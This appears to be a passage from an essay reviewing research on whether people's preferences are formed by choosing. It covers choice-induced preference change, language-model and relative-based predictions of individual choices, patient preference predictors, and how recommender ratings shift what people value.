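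The effect is real but modest. If two groups had bell-shaped results and differed by a d of 0.40, a random person from the choosing group would show a larger spread than a random person from the control group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. d does not measure how many points people's ratings move, because a tiny movement can produce a large d if everyone moves by about the same amount.

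Alós-Ferrer and Granic asked whether the effect extends to economic choices because economists estimate preferences from past choices. If each choice alters the preference behind it, those estimates will always be out of date. Ana's advisory system would have the same problem with its record of her choices.

Their experiment used lotteries with real payments. One target lottery, for example, paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants first chose between it and a copy whose top prize was 20 pence lower, so they took the target. Others saw a copy whose top prize was 20 pence higher, so they rejected the target. Everyone then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse, such as a 38% chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so if picking something makes people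 like it more, the first group should have taken the targets more often in this second choice.

Choosing a lottery did not make people more likely to choose it later in an experiment by Alós-Ferrer and Granic, who had fixed their hypothesis and analysis before collecting data. Among the 586 people who never picked a plainly worse lottery, those who had earlier chosen the target lotteries chose them 6.05 times out of 8, and those who had earlier rejected them chose them 6.02 times. In the four closest comparisons, the figures were about 60% and 58%, a gap that could easily be chance.

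This is strong evidence that picking something doesn't automatically make people like it more, but weak evidence about choices like Ana's, because people can take an extra 20 pence without working out what they value. Alós-Ferrer and Granic accept that choices involving a real trade-off might have a different effect, and they think the problem of how to test this properly with economic choices is unsolved.

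### Choices that could not reveal a liking

Another way to avoid Chen and Risen's objection is to make the choice independent of what the person likes. In 2010, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues told participants that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too quickly for them to read consciously. Participants pressed a key to pick one and then saw which destination they had supposedly chosen. Only nonsense strings had flashed up, so the choices could not reflect existing tastes. Their ratings of the destinations they thought they had chosen still rose afterwards. When a computer openly made the choice instead, their ratings did not change. Izuma and Murayama point out that the effect was weak and statistically significant only by a lenient test.

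In *I Choose, Therefore I Like* (2013), Nakamura and Kawabata used the same trick with computer-generated faces. When 20 people thought they were picking the face they preferred, their ratings of the picked faces rose. Another 20 people tried to pick the face they liked less, and their ratings did not change. In a third experiment, picking the rounder face did not raise ratings either. So attending to a face and pressing a key for it was not enough to make people like it more.

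These results fit self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their own tastes from their behaviour, much as they would infer a stranger's. Someone who thinks she picked a face because she likes it has some evidence of her taste, but picking the rounder face gives her none. The theory might also explain why the lottery experiment found no effect, since taking an extra 20 pence shows only that a person likes money. But it doesn't explain why picking the less attractive face left ratings unchanged, since that choice seems to reveal just as much about a person's taste.

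Nakamura and Kawabata's last experiment complicates this explanation. Immediately after the choices, they told 22 people that their picks had been random and made sure that everyone understood why. The ratings of the picked faces still rose. If people had simply reasoned "I chose this, so I must like it", learning that they had not really chosen it should have removed their reason to like it more. Perhaps the new liking forms quickly and then outlasts the belief that produced it. But the experiment was small and had no comparison group that wasn't told, so telling people may have removed part of the effect.

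Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's chosen option for another. Petter Johansson and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 by showing people pairs of photographs, asking which face was more attractive, and sometimes handing them the rejected face as if it were the chosen one. Most people did not object, and many explained their choice as if they had picked that face.

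Johansson's team later reported that people also came to prefer the swapped face. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found a flaw in that evidence: participants had always rated the supposedly chosen face first. They instead collected all the ratings later and in random order. Each of their 32 participants judged 20 pairs and saw five swaps. Participants reported only 16.9% of the swaps at the time, though by the end three-quarters of participants had mentioned a problem of this kind.

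Taya and colleagues measured how much more attractive people found the face they had originally picked than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of each person's own ratings. The gap was 0.68 when people only chose, 0.91 when they also wrote reasons for the face they had really picked, and 0.38 when they wrote reasons for the face swapped in for it. On average, the swap weakened people's original preference but did not reverse it. Writing reasons widened the gap when there was no swap, so some of the change may come from defending a choice rather than making it.

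About two weeks later, the researchers asked for new ratings, and 25 people replied. The gaps were now 0.54, 0.58 and 0.55, so the effect of the swaps had gone. Sharot and colleagues have reported changes that lasted about three years, but Izuma and Murayama doubt that evidence. The comparison relied on choices participants made at the end of the three years, which may have contained a different amount of error. Sharot and colleagues also did not report a significant difference from the control at that point.

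Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, compared results from Sharot's group, where the effect was about 0.07 after a blind choice and 0.38 after an ordinary one. They take the difference as a sign that justifying a choice afterwards contributes little. However, rating error inflates the figure for ordinary choices. In the rate-rate-choose control, error alone produced about 0.11, which leaves 0.27. By this rough comparison across different experiments, believing that one has chosen accounts for about a quarter of the effect, and something that happens only in real choices accounts for the rest.

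### Values that move while people decide

Deliberation is one possible explanation for the rest. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024), Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues looked for changes in value during a long series of choices. They reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from $0 to $3, and then made 210 choices between pairs. The participants chose the snack they had valued more highly only 64% of the time.

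Random error, researchers' usual explanation for such mismatches, would not depend on how much time passed between choices. But when the same pair came up twice, people were more likely to repeat their first choice if it was recent. For most participants, Zylberberg and colleagues could also predict a choice better from the person's other choices than from their stated prices.

They then fitted a simple rule to each person's choices. It starts from the stated prices and, after every choice, adds a fixed amount to the value of the chosen snack and subtracts the same amount from the other. The amount that best predicted later choices was $0.18 on average. Suppose someone values crisps at $1.50 and chocolate at $1.40, but picks the chocolate. The rule then values the crisps at $1.32 and the chocolate at $1.58, which turns a $0.10 lead for the crisps into a $0.26 lead for the chocolate.

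Zylberberg and colleagues tested whether Chen and Risen's objection could explain this result. If the stated prices were slightly wrong, the rule could improve predictions by gradually correcting them from a person's choices, even if the person's values never changed. The researchers therefore applied the rule to each person's choices in reverse order. Fixed values should produce equally good predictions in either order, but the predictions were better in the original order. They found the same in a second set of data. In a third, where participants alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less, the order made no significant difference.

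Zylberberg and colleagues can explain the estimated $0.18 rise in a snack's value after each choice without assuming that choosing causes it. In their model, the value of a snack drifts as a person thinks about it, because she recalls different things or notices that she wants something salty. When the snack comes up again, its value starts from where it last stopped. She picks the chocolate because its value has drifted upwards, and she will probably pick it again soon because its value is still high. When the researchers simulated choices with this model and fitted their rule to them, the fitted values still rose after each choice. So the $0.18 measures how strongly successive choices are correlated, and it may include no effect of choosing.

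Lee and Daunizeau defend a similar idea, that people facing a close choice keep reassessing the options until they feel confident enough to decide. They tested it by having 123 people rate 108 sweet snacks twice and choose between them. From the first rating to the second, the gap between chosen and rejected snacks grew by 5.0 points on their rating scale when people chose before the second rating, and by 2.6 points when they chose after it. A choice made after both ratings can't have changed them, so about half of the apparent change was an artefact.

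Lee and Daunizeau argued that the two theories make opposite predictions about confidence. If people change their ratings to relieve discomfort, the ratings should change most after choices that people feel unsure about. If people reassess the options until one seems clearly better, larger changes should accompany higher confidence in the choice, and people should reassess more when they were unsure of their first ratings. When Lee and Daunizeau compared each person's choices with one another, they found that the ratings of the two options moved further apart when the person had been less sure of the first ratings, and when the person chose with more confidence.

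The evidence is less decisive than Lee and Daunizeau suggest. Someone who is unsure how much she likes a snack probably rates it more randomly, and random ratings alone can produce a spread. The link between the spread and unsure ratings was not significantly weaker in the control group, and the link with confidence was only just weaker. People also reported their confidence after choosing, so quick rationalisation could have raised both their confidence and the later ratings. Lee and Daunizeau acknowledge that they were not trying to prove that the change happens during the decision.

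They also discuss brain studies, which give mixed evidence on when the change happens. In several, brain activity during the choice predicted how much people's ratings would change. In two others, researchers reduced the change by disturbing brain activity after the choice, though they may have been disrupting values that had formed earlier. The job-offer experiments by Simon and colleagues remain the clearest evidence of a change before the choice, because the students' ratings moved towards an offer before they had formally picked it.

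The timing of the shift affects what an adviser could do. If preferences shifted only after a choice, Ana would tend to come to prefer almost any job she took on a system's recommendation, even if she accepted the recommendation without thinking. If they shift while she deliberates, a system would influence her mainly through what it gave her to think about, and by the time she signed on Friday she would already prefer the job she was choosing. Premise 2 should then say that Ana forms part of her preference by deliberating. The argument would still count against a system that named her preferred job on Monday.

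### Construction, discovery or drifting attention

A change in ratings does not show that a person had no preference beforehand. Someone whose rating moves from 5.5 to 6 already liked the item somewhat. Premise 2 requires that Ana has not yet ranked the two jobs, and equal ratings can't establish that. Someone who rates two posters at 5.5 might be indifferent between them, prefer one slightly, or be unable to rank them. Researchers could distinguish indifference from the lack of a ranking with the small-improvement test, by adding a small sum of money to one item before the choice. None of the experiments in this section did this.

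Discovery could explain much of what happens in ordinary choices. When people compare two snacks carefully, they may notice features they ignored when rating each one alone, and so learn what they would have liked all along. Lee and Daunizeau's participants were surer of their ratings after choosing, but the increase was not significantly larger than in the control group, so practice alone may explain it.

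Participants in the blind-choice experiments could not have been discovering preferences they already had, because chance decided which face each participant seemed to pick, and her liking for that face rose whichever it was. If she had pressed the other key, she would have ended up favouring the other face. Only a constructed preference would depend on the choice in this way, so these small experiments support premise 2 more strongly than the much larger body of work on ordinary choices. However, they show only that chance can slightly change how much someone likes something, and leave open whether it can create a preference where there was none.

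The snack data fit a third possibility, that Ana's values shift with whatever is on her mind. Pay may matter more to her when she has just paid her rent, and freedom may matter more after an argument with her manager. An adviser could ask her on several days and look for an answer that keeps coming back. If there were one, she would have a settled preference that the shifts had hidden. If her answers kept following her mood, their average would depend on how often each mood occurred, and she would still have to decide which mood to trust.

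How long the changes last should help to tell these explanations apart. A preference that Ana discovers should last, and so should one that she makes her own by committing to it, as Chang describes. The shifts that researchers have followed up are less stable. The swapped faces lost their advantage within about two weeks, and the job ratings in the experiments by Simon and colleagues returned to their earlier levels within minutes. This evidence suggests that much of what happens during a choice is a temporary shift that helps people decide. But a temporary shift can still have lasting results if Ana signs a contract before it fades.

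### Beyond near-ties and snacks

Nearly all these experiments use pairs that people rated about equally. Lee and Daunizeau included some wider gaps and found a smaller spread when the first ratings were further apart. The simulations showed that rating error explains part of this pattern, but the pattern was significantly stronger when people chose after the first rating and before the second than in the control group. So the effect of choosing also seems to shrink as the gap between the first ratings grows.

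Under the fitted rule for snacks, each choice shifts the gap between two snacks by $0.36 in favor of the chosen one, which is enough to reverse a lead of $0.10. To reverse a lead of $1.50, a person would have to pick the less valued snack five times in a row, and she would rarely pick it even once. The rule gives every choice the same effect, however large the lead, so it probably overstates the effect in lopsided cases. Nothing here suggests that Ana would come to prefer the third offer, with its worse pay and less freedom, merely because she had picked it.

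Limiting the effect to near-ties only slightly weakens the argument about Ana, because that argument concerns only pairs that her existing preferences leave unranked. But two snacks with the same rating are a poor model of her two jobs. The jobs are hard to rank because each has a large advantage that the other lacks, whereas the snacks offer similar pleasures and she could make up for a bad choice tomorrow.

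Of these experiments, a study of voting comes closest to a serious matter. In *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (2020), Hornsby and Love asked 953 Americans to vote for one of two fictional candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. Participants then learned their chosen candidate's randomly assigned view on abortion, immigration or trade, and marked their own view on a scale from 1 to 100, where higher numbers were more right-wing. The median was 56 among participants whose candidate held the right-wing view and 39 among those whose candidate held the left-wing one.

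Most of the difference came from people who leaned Republican, whose medians were 82 and 49.5. Among those who leaned Democratic, the medians were 40 and 31.5, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. Hornsby and Love explain the result with a model in which people shift their preferences towards the features of whatever they last chose. If Ana took the well-paid job, she would come to care more about pay in general and then favour other well-paid jobs she had never considered.

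Their experiment does not establish that voting caused the shift. Every participant voted, so there was no comparison group that was assigned a candidate. The question also asked how far people agreed with "your candidate's newly revealed opinion", which may have prompted some of them to be loyal. Participants answered straight away, so we don't know whether anyone still held the new view the next day.

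Hornsby and Love cite a study of 283,000 British shoppers, who became more likely to buy a product again the more often they had already repeated the purchase. Buying a product may make people like it, but the shoppers who have bought the same coffee ten times in a row will also include many who liked it best from the start. Unless researchers can separate these shoppers from those who came to like the coffee by buying it, Chen and Risen's objection applies here too.

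Researchers have studied careers less, and the results are harder to trust. Izuma and Murayama list studies of job choice by Vroom and by Lawler and colleagues among those most exposed to the rating artefact. Simon and colleagues had students weigh job offers, but the students did not have to take a job. A real job might have a larger effect on what Ana likes, since she would have years to find reasons for having taken it, or a smaller one, since she could also find out in that time that she was wrong.

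Researchers could test this without interfering in anyone's career. They could ask graduates with two job offers to rate both jobs twice on the day the second offer arrives, and then record which job each graduate takes. Any widening of the gap between the job taken and the job turned down, from the first rating to the second, would come from rating error. Half of the graduates, picked at random, could rate the jobs again just before signing and the other half just after. Extra widening just before signing would show how far a week of deliberation had moved them, and any further widening among those who rated after signing would show what signing added.

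## Studies of how well models and relatives predict a person's choices

Models that have seen a few of a person's decisions can often predict the next ones, though one might expect this to be hard if people form part of their preferences while choosing. The simplest explanation is that the person already had a preference for the model to find. The models' success is the best evidence against the argument about Ana. Its strength depends on which choices the models predict correctly and how often people would give the same answer twice.

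### Two choices against a written description

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show*, asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The participants later chose from 13 new but similar pairs. Ellis and Huang gave the language model Claude Opus 4.5 either a participant's earlier choices or her written instructions, and counted how many of her new choices it predicted. A cash bonus could depend on any of these decisions, including the model's, so participants had a reason to write useful instructions.

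| What the model knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Her choices between two easy pairs | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| All 13 of her earlier choices | 74% |

Two choices between hard pairs were enough to match the written instructions. A standard economic formula for attitudes to risk, fitted to each person's 13 choices, scored 75%. The success of such a simple formula suggests that many participants already had a fairly stable attitude to risk before the study.

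The result for two choices is less impressive than it sounds, because the instructions were easy to beat. A model scored 73% when it read instructions that Claude had written using the person's choices. Information about the person also helped only a little. The model got about 8.5 of the 13 new choices right without any, and about 9.6 with all her earlier choices.

Accuracy also varied with difficulty. The model that saw people's earlier choices predicted 99% of their decisions on easy pairs, in which one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average, and 69% on hard pairs, in which the average payouts were closer. The easy pairs resemble Ana's choice between the freer job and the third offer, where she clearly has a preference already.

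The model was less accurate for people whose choices were inconsistent. For example, suppose someone prefers a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one. Dividing both chances by four gives her a choice between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger one. Under standard theory, she should still choose the smaller prize, but many people switch. Three-quarters of the participants showed at least one inconsistency of this general kind. Each additional inconsistency, up to four, lowered the model's accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points when it predicted from their choices and 4.1 points when it predicted from their instructions.

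Ellis and Huang suggest that these people may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. But people who chose partly at random would also contradict themselves and be hard to predict. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed to ask exactly the same questions again.

### Simulated people scored against the real ones

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had participants answer the same questions twice, two weeks apart. In the latest version of the study, they used Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate 1,052 American adults, each of whom had given a two-hour interview about their life and opinions. They compared the simulations' answers with the real people's on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family.

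Always giving the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. A simulation given only basic facts such as age, race and political leaning scored 60.4%, and one given the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions scored 72.8%. The participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the best-informed simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between always giving the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. That is good evidence that many people have settled attitudes on these subjects. Some of the accuracy came from lookup, since the interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten.

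Adding interview and survey answers did not help the simulations predict choices that involved real money, such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions were off by 0.29 on average with those answers and by 0.27 with only the basic facts. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, while people's own repeated choices differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues attribute the errors to the models, which predicted that people would act more like calculating maximisers than they do. So the failure does not show that people lacked preferences in these games, and their consistency suggests that many had them.

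In other simulations, personal information has helped much less. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with people who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves. They gave a language model each person's answers to create a "digital twin", and compared the twin with the person on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. On a measure where 1 means a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. The same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between people and their twins was only 0.20, so the twins predicted poorly who would score high and who would score low.

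The project behind these twins had reported about 72% accuracy on its own test questions, or 88% of people's consistency with their own answers. But it had not tested a model given only basic facts such as age and education. In the new studies, such a model scored 0.746, almost the same as the full twins. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*, explain how a simulation can look accurate without capturing much about any particular person. If researchers shuffled the twins' answers among the participants, the averages would stay the same, but each answer would belong to the wrong person. In tests on behavioural experiments, they found that the twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average.

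A system could also predict Ana's decision this way, by learning that most people with the same two job offers take the well-paid one. It might often be right, but that would not be evidence that she already preferred that job.

### How a model can beat a person's own last answer

Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains, a score of 1.0 then means that the simulation matches a person's answers as closely as her own answers two weeks later do. Scores above 1.0 are possible.

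Suppose Ana would pick the well-paid job, A, 75% of the times she was asked and the freer job, B, the other 25%, with each answer independent of the last. If she were asked twice, the chance that she would pick A both times is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and the chance that she would pick B both times is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so her two answers would match 62.5% of the time. A model that always predicts A would be right 75% of the time, which gives it a score of 75 ÷ 62.5 = 1.2.

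| Chance that Ana picks A on any occasion | Two of her answers agree | A model that always says "A" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a person picks A with probability p each time she is asked, and p is between 50% and 100%, a model that always predicts A is right more often than a prediction that she will repeat her last answer. This is because her last answer is sometimes an unusual one for her. The difference in accuracy is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is largest when p is 75%. The model can therefore predict her choice better than her own last answer does, even though she has no settled preference.

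The rate at which people repeat their own answers doesn't determine the highest accuracy a model could reach. If everyone in a group picked A 75% of the time, two answers from the same person would agree 62.5% of the time, and the best model would be right 75% of the time. The agreement rate would also be 62.5% if a quarter of the group always gave the same answer and the rest chose between the two options at random, but then no model could be right more than 62.5% of the time. If every question in the survey used by Park and colleagues had offered only two answers, the 79.5% agreement rate they reported would be compatible with a maximum accuracy anywhere from 79.5% to about 88%.

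The calculation assumes that one answer does not affect the next. But people may remember what they said or still be in the same mood, and the snack experiments found that people were more likely to repeat a recent choice. Ana's last answer could therefore be a better guide than the table implies, at least for a few days.

If pay does matter more to Ana on most days, a steady 75% tendency may still be a weak preference. But it would not make B a mistake on the days she picks it. If she has to sign once, the system can show her which way she usually leans, but she may still wonder whether to follow that tendency.

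### How often people change their minds about who gets a kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed responses from 52 people, who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session included six repeated pairs of patients, with the details in a different order so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

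On three of these pairs, nearly everyone agreed about who should get the kidney, and individuals gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the other three, which divided people, individuals did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

These percentages can make people seem more consistent than they were. Boerstler and colleagues counted how often each person gave the more common of their two answers, so nobody could score below 50%, and someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average. If a person gives their more common answer 86% of the time, two of their answers picked at random will match about 76% of the time.

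People do not seem to have changed their answers because they were rushing. On one of the disputed pairs, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They changed their answers more often when a model fitted to their choices gave the two patients similar scores. But Boerstler and colleagues fitted that model partly to the repeated choices, so repeatedly switching between two patients would tend to make their scores similar. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise*, by estimating people's weights only from the other pairs, and still found that answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were similar.

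The study covered 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. Forecasts for the least stable group also got significantly worse over time in three of four tests. A constant 75% chance of giving one answer would not produce that decline, so these people's tendencies may themselves have been changing.

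More stable participants changed in a different way, basing their later decisions on fewer features of the patients. Their choices alone don't show why. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case a model should learn from their later choices, or getting tired, in which case it should not.

In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) found that some people changed their opinion about whether a feature mattered while they were reasoning about it. Two did so when asked why a patient's dependents should count. This fits premise 2 as amended, with deliberation forming the preference, though these people could also have been discovering a view they already held.

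The kidney studies support a limited version of the argument. They give no reason to doubt that people have settled preferences in clear cases. In close cases, a model can usually predict people's answers, but a substantial minority of those answers would be different on another day.

### Three reasons why answers change

Ana might change her answer because she weighs real considerations differently each time, because she has no attitude on the matter, or because the wording sways her. Ghafouri and colleagues found apparent examples of all three in people's ratings of chatbot answers and harmful requests.

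One person rated the same exchange, in which a chatbot replied to "Hello" with a greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. People's values have little bearing on a greeting, so these ratings probably didn't reflect any attitude. Another person gave 87 and later 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem balanced or evasive, and it is reasonable to care about both, so the person may have constructed a new preference each time.

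In the most alarming example, one person rated two requests for help with making a nuclear reactor dangerous. The requests were much the same except for their technical terms, but the person rated the first 100 for harmfulness and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference. But it looks like an effect of surface wording, which they say elsewhere that developers should separate from constructed preferences.

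They also examined 44 cases in which someone rated the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 of these to a lack of any attitude and 14 to constructed preferences. These counts are rough because the classification relies on what the exchange was about. If researchers assume that nobody has an attitude to a greeting, they will count every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a lack of attitude.

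The distinction still matters for Ana. Suppose again that her system finds that she picks A 75% of the time. If she constructs her preference each time, this is how often she puts pay first after thinking the jobs over. But she might have no view and click whichever job is at the top of the screen, where A appears three times out of four. Or she might pick A whenever its description includes the word "secure", as it does three times out of four. The system could be equally accurate in all three cases. If its developers shuffled the order, she would pick A only 50% of the time in the second case, and if they dropped the word "secure", the same might happen in the third. Only in the first case would she learn anything worth considering about the jobs from the 75%.

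### Relatives who must guess

Doctors often treat patients who are unconscious or too ill to decide for themselves. In many countries, a relative or other surrogate then tries to make the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided if able, and a moral claim that doctors should act on the answer.

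Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would choose. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations, and surrogates guessed their answers correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates were no more accurate if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. But the evidence on discussion is mixed, since a later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, includes a 1994 study in which surrogates were more accurate if they had talked about the patient's preferences.

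Surrogates can also be highly accurate without knowing what the individual patient wants, if nearly all patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered a stroke that doctors could treat with a clot-dissolving drug. The surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would want the drug 96% of the time. But 97.5% of patients wanted it, and 97.5% of surrogates predicted that their patient would, so guesses made at that rate without any knowledge of the individual patient would have been right about 95% of the time. Only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug had a surrogate who predicted the refusal.

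Shalowitz and colleagues tried a crude rule based on surveys of the American public. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases, which were probably easier to predict than average.

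Shalowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. If each person has a settled view, a doctor can find out what a patient wants by learning more about him. But if each person would refuse treatment on three days out of four, the survey would give the same 75%, and learning more about a patient would not reveal a definite answer. The surrogate studies mostly compare a relative's guess with an answer the patient gave once, so they cannot separate relatives' ignorance from patients' changes of mind.

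### Machines that guess for them

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor". As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences, and use the results to estimate what a similar patient would want. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first working version with machine learning, using data from 1,811 Swiss people. It predicted preferences about treatment after a cardiac arrest with an accuracy of at most 70.6%. According to *AI help in predicting the patient's will*, an account from the Technical University of Munich, it did as well as the participants' relatives or better.

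Critics object that a decision about a patient should reflect his own values. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the worry that a predictor threatens his autonomy if it relies on broad correlations with race, age or social class. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded by proposing to train a language model on information about the individual, which could include his emails, medical records or answers to questionnaires. They have not yet finished their own prototype.

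In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answer, among other objections, the claim that a language model cannot understand a patient's reasons. They reply that it helps to know Grandpa would refuse treatment if he were in a coma, even if nobody knows why. That is right if Grandpa had made up his mind, but if he never had, his reasons may be his family's best guide, and a prediction alone leaves them out.

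Another objection is that nobody can check the predictions. The patient can't confirm them while he is incapacitated, and if he recovers, the illness may have changed what he wants. Earp and colleagues accept this but point out that it applies equally to relatives' predictions. They propose testing every method on people who can still answer, ideally including some who are about to lose the ability to decide. Critics also say that patients are bad at predicting their own future preferences. Earp and colleagues similarly reply that a predictor only has to improve on what doctors have now.

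This is a strong reply if the patient had a preference. But Earp and colleagues treat the problem as a lack of knowledge about what the patient prefers, and some patients may not have a preference to discover. Thomas's answer about the operation, for example, depended on which risks his doctor stressed. If he loses consciousness before she speaks to him, there is no single answer to what he would have decided, because it depends on what she would have said. A more accurate predictor might estimate which risks she was likelier to stress, but it would then be predicting the doctor's behavior, not a preference Thomas already had.

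The argument about Ana changes in two ways for a patient like Thomas. He cannot form the missing part of his preference by choosing, so leaving the decision to him helps only if he may recover in time to make it. And while he is unconscious, the prediction cannot lead him to agree with it, so step 6 does not apply. If he later recovers, he may be content with whatever his doctors did, but his contentment would not prove that the prediction was right.

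Step 3 still applies to Thomas, and in a sense the problem is worse for him, because his preference may never exist. But somebody has to decide, so the lack of a fact about what he prefers is a weaker objection to using a predictor for him than for Ana. His doctors could reasonably treat a forecast as evidence of what he cared about and weigh it along with his medical interests and his family's views, but they should not describe it as his decision. If he had refused blood transfusions all his life on religious grounds, he would have a settled preference for them to follow.

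Surrogates seem to want predictors to have this kind of supporting role. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, but many thought surrogates should decide how to use the predictions. The other five said they would not use a predictor, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests and not on what the patient would have chosen.

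Some commentators have suggested using a personalised predictor earlier, to draft the patient's written instructions while he can still correct them. This would give him a chance to form a preference, which he doesn't have when the prediction is made later. It would also bring back the problem of self-confirming recommendations, since someone like Thomas might sign the draft whatever it contained.

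## Experiments and field data on how recommendations change preferences

Online recommendations make it fairly easy to test whether someone like Thomas would agree with whatever advice they received, because a researcher can change the number shown with a film or song without changing the film or song itself.

The results depend on what the researchers measure. After being advised to take the well-paid job, Ana might rate it higher but still sign for the freer one. Or she might sign for the well-paid job but, a month later, want what she wanted before. Evidence that advice changes ratings doesn't show that it changes choices, and neither kind of change shows that her preferences have changed permanently.

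### Ratings that follow the prediction

Streaming services and shops often predict how many stars a person will give something. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) describes three laboratory experiments that altered such predictions. In the first two, people rated a television programme immediately after watching it, and their ratings moved towards the prediction they were shown. The third experiment, which used jokes, varied the size of the distortion for each participant, and ratings moved roughly in proportion to it.

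Psychologists use the term anchoring when a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. A plainly irrelevant figure anchored the students who priced wine after thinking about their social security numbers. A predicted rating, by contrast, is supposed to reflect the person's own taste, and its effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was. It makes sense for a viewer to rely on such a prediction before watching a programme, but it is stranger to do so afterwards, when she knows better than anyone whether she enjoyed it.

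Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that viewers construct their preference and that the prediction anchors it. But a rating depends on both how much someone enjoyed the programme and which number she thinks fits that enjoyment. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, which reports related experiments by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, found that graphical displays biased ratings less than numerical ones, though no design removed the bias. Part of the effect arose because the prediction and the answer used similar scales. So some viewers may have enjoyed the programme just as much as they would have without the prediction, but given it a different rating.

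### What people pay and what they pick

Asking people for a price instead of a rating avoids some of this problem. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (Adomavicius et al., 2018) reports three experiments with digital songs. In the first, researchers showed participants random star ratings, which the participants took to be predictions of their own taste. According to the Carlson School of Management, each extra star raised the price people would pay by 10–15%.

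Chance determined what the participants favoured, as in the blind-choice experiments, so they were not discovering existing tastes. But they may have been misinformed about the songs without their tastes changing. A person who is unsure whether she will enjoy a song has good reason to pay more if a system that models her taste predicts that she will. Bernheim and Rangel would probably exclude the participants' choices, since they rested on false beliefs about the songs.

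In one experiment, *Songs of a Future Past* (Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli, 2020), participants bought songs with real money after exploring them at leisure, and star ratings, download counts and recommendations had no such influence. Perhaps people rely on recommendations when they know little about a song, and stop once they have listened to it properly. That would not explain why star ratings affect how people rate programmes they have just watched.

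The marketing researchers Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray studied shopping agents, programs that ask a shopper what matters to her and then rank the products. In a controlled shopping experiment, they found that a feature weighed more heavily in people's purchases if the agent had asked about it. The effect could continue when people later chose without the agent.

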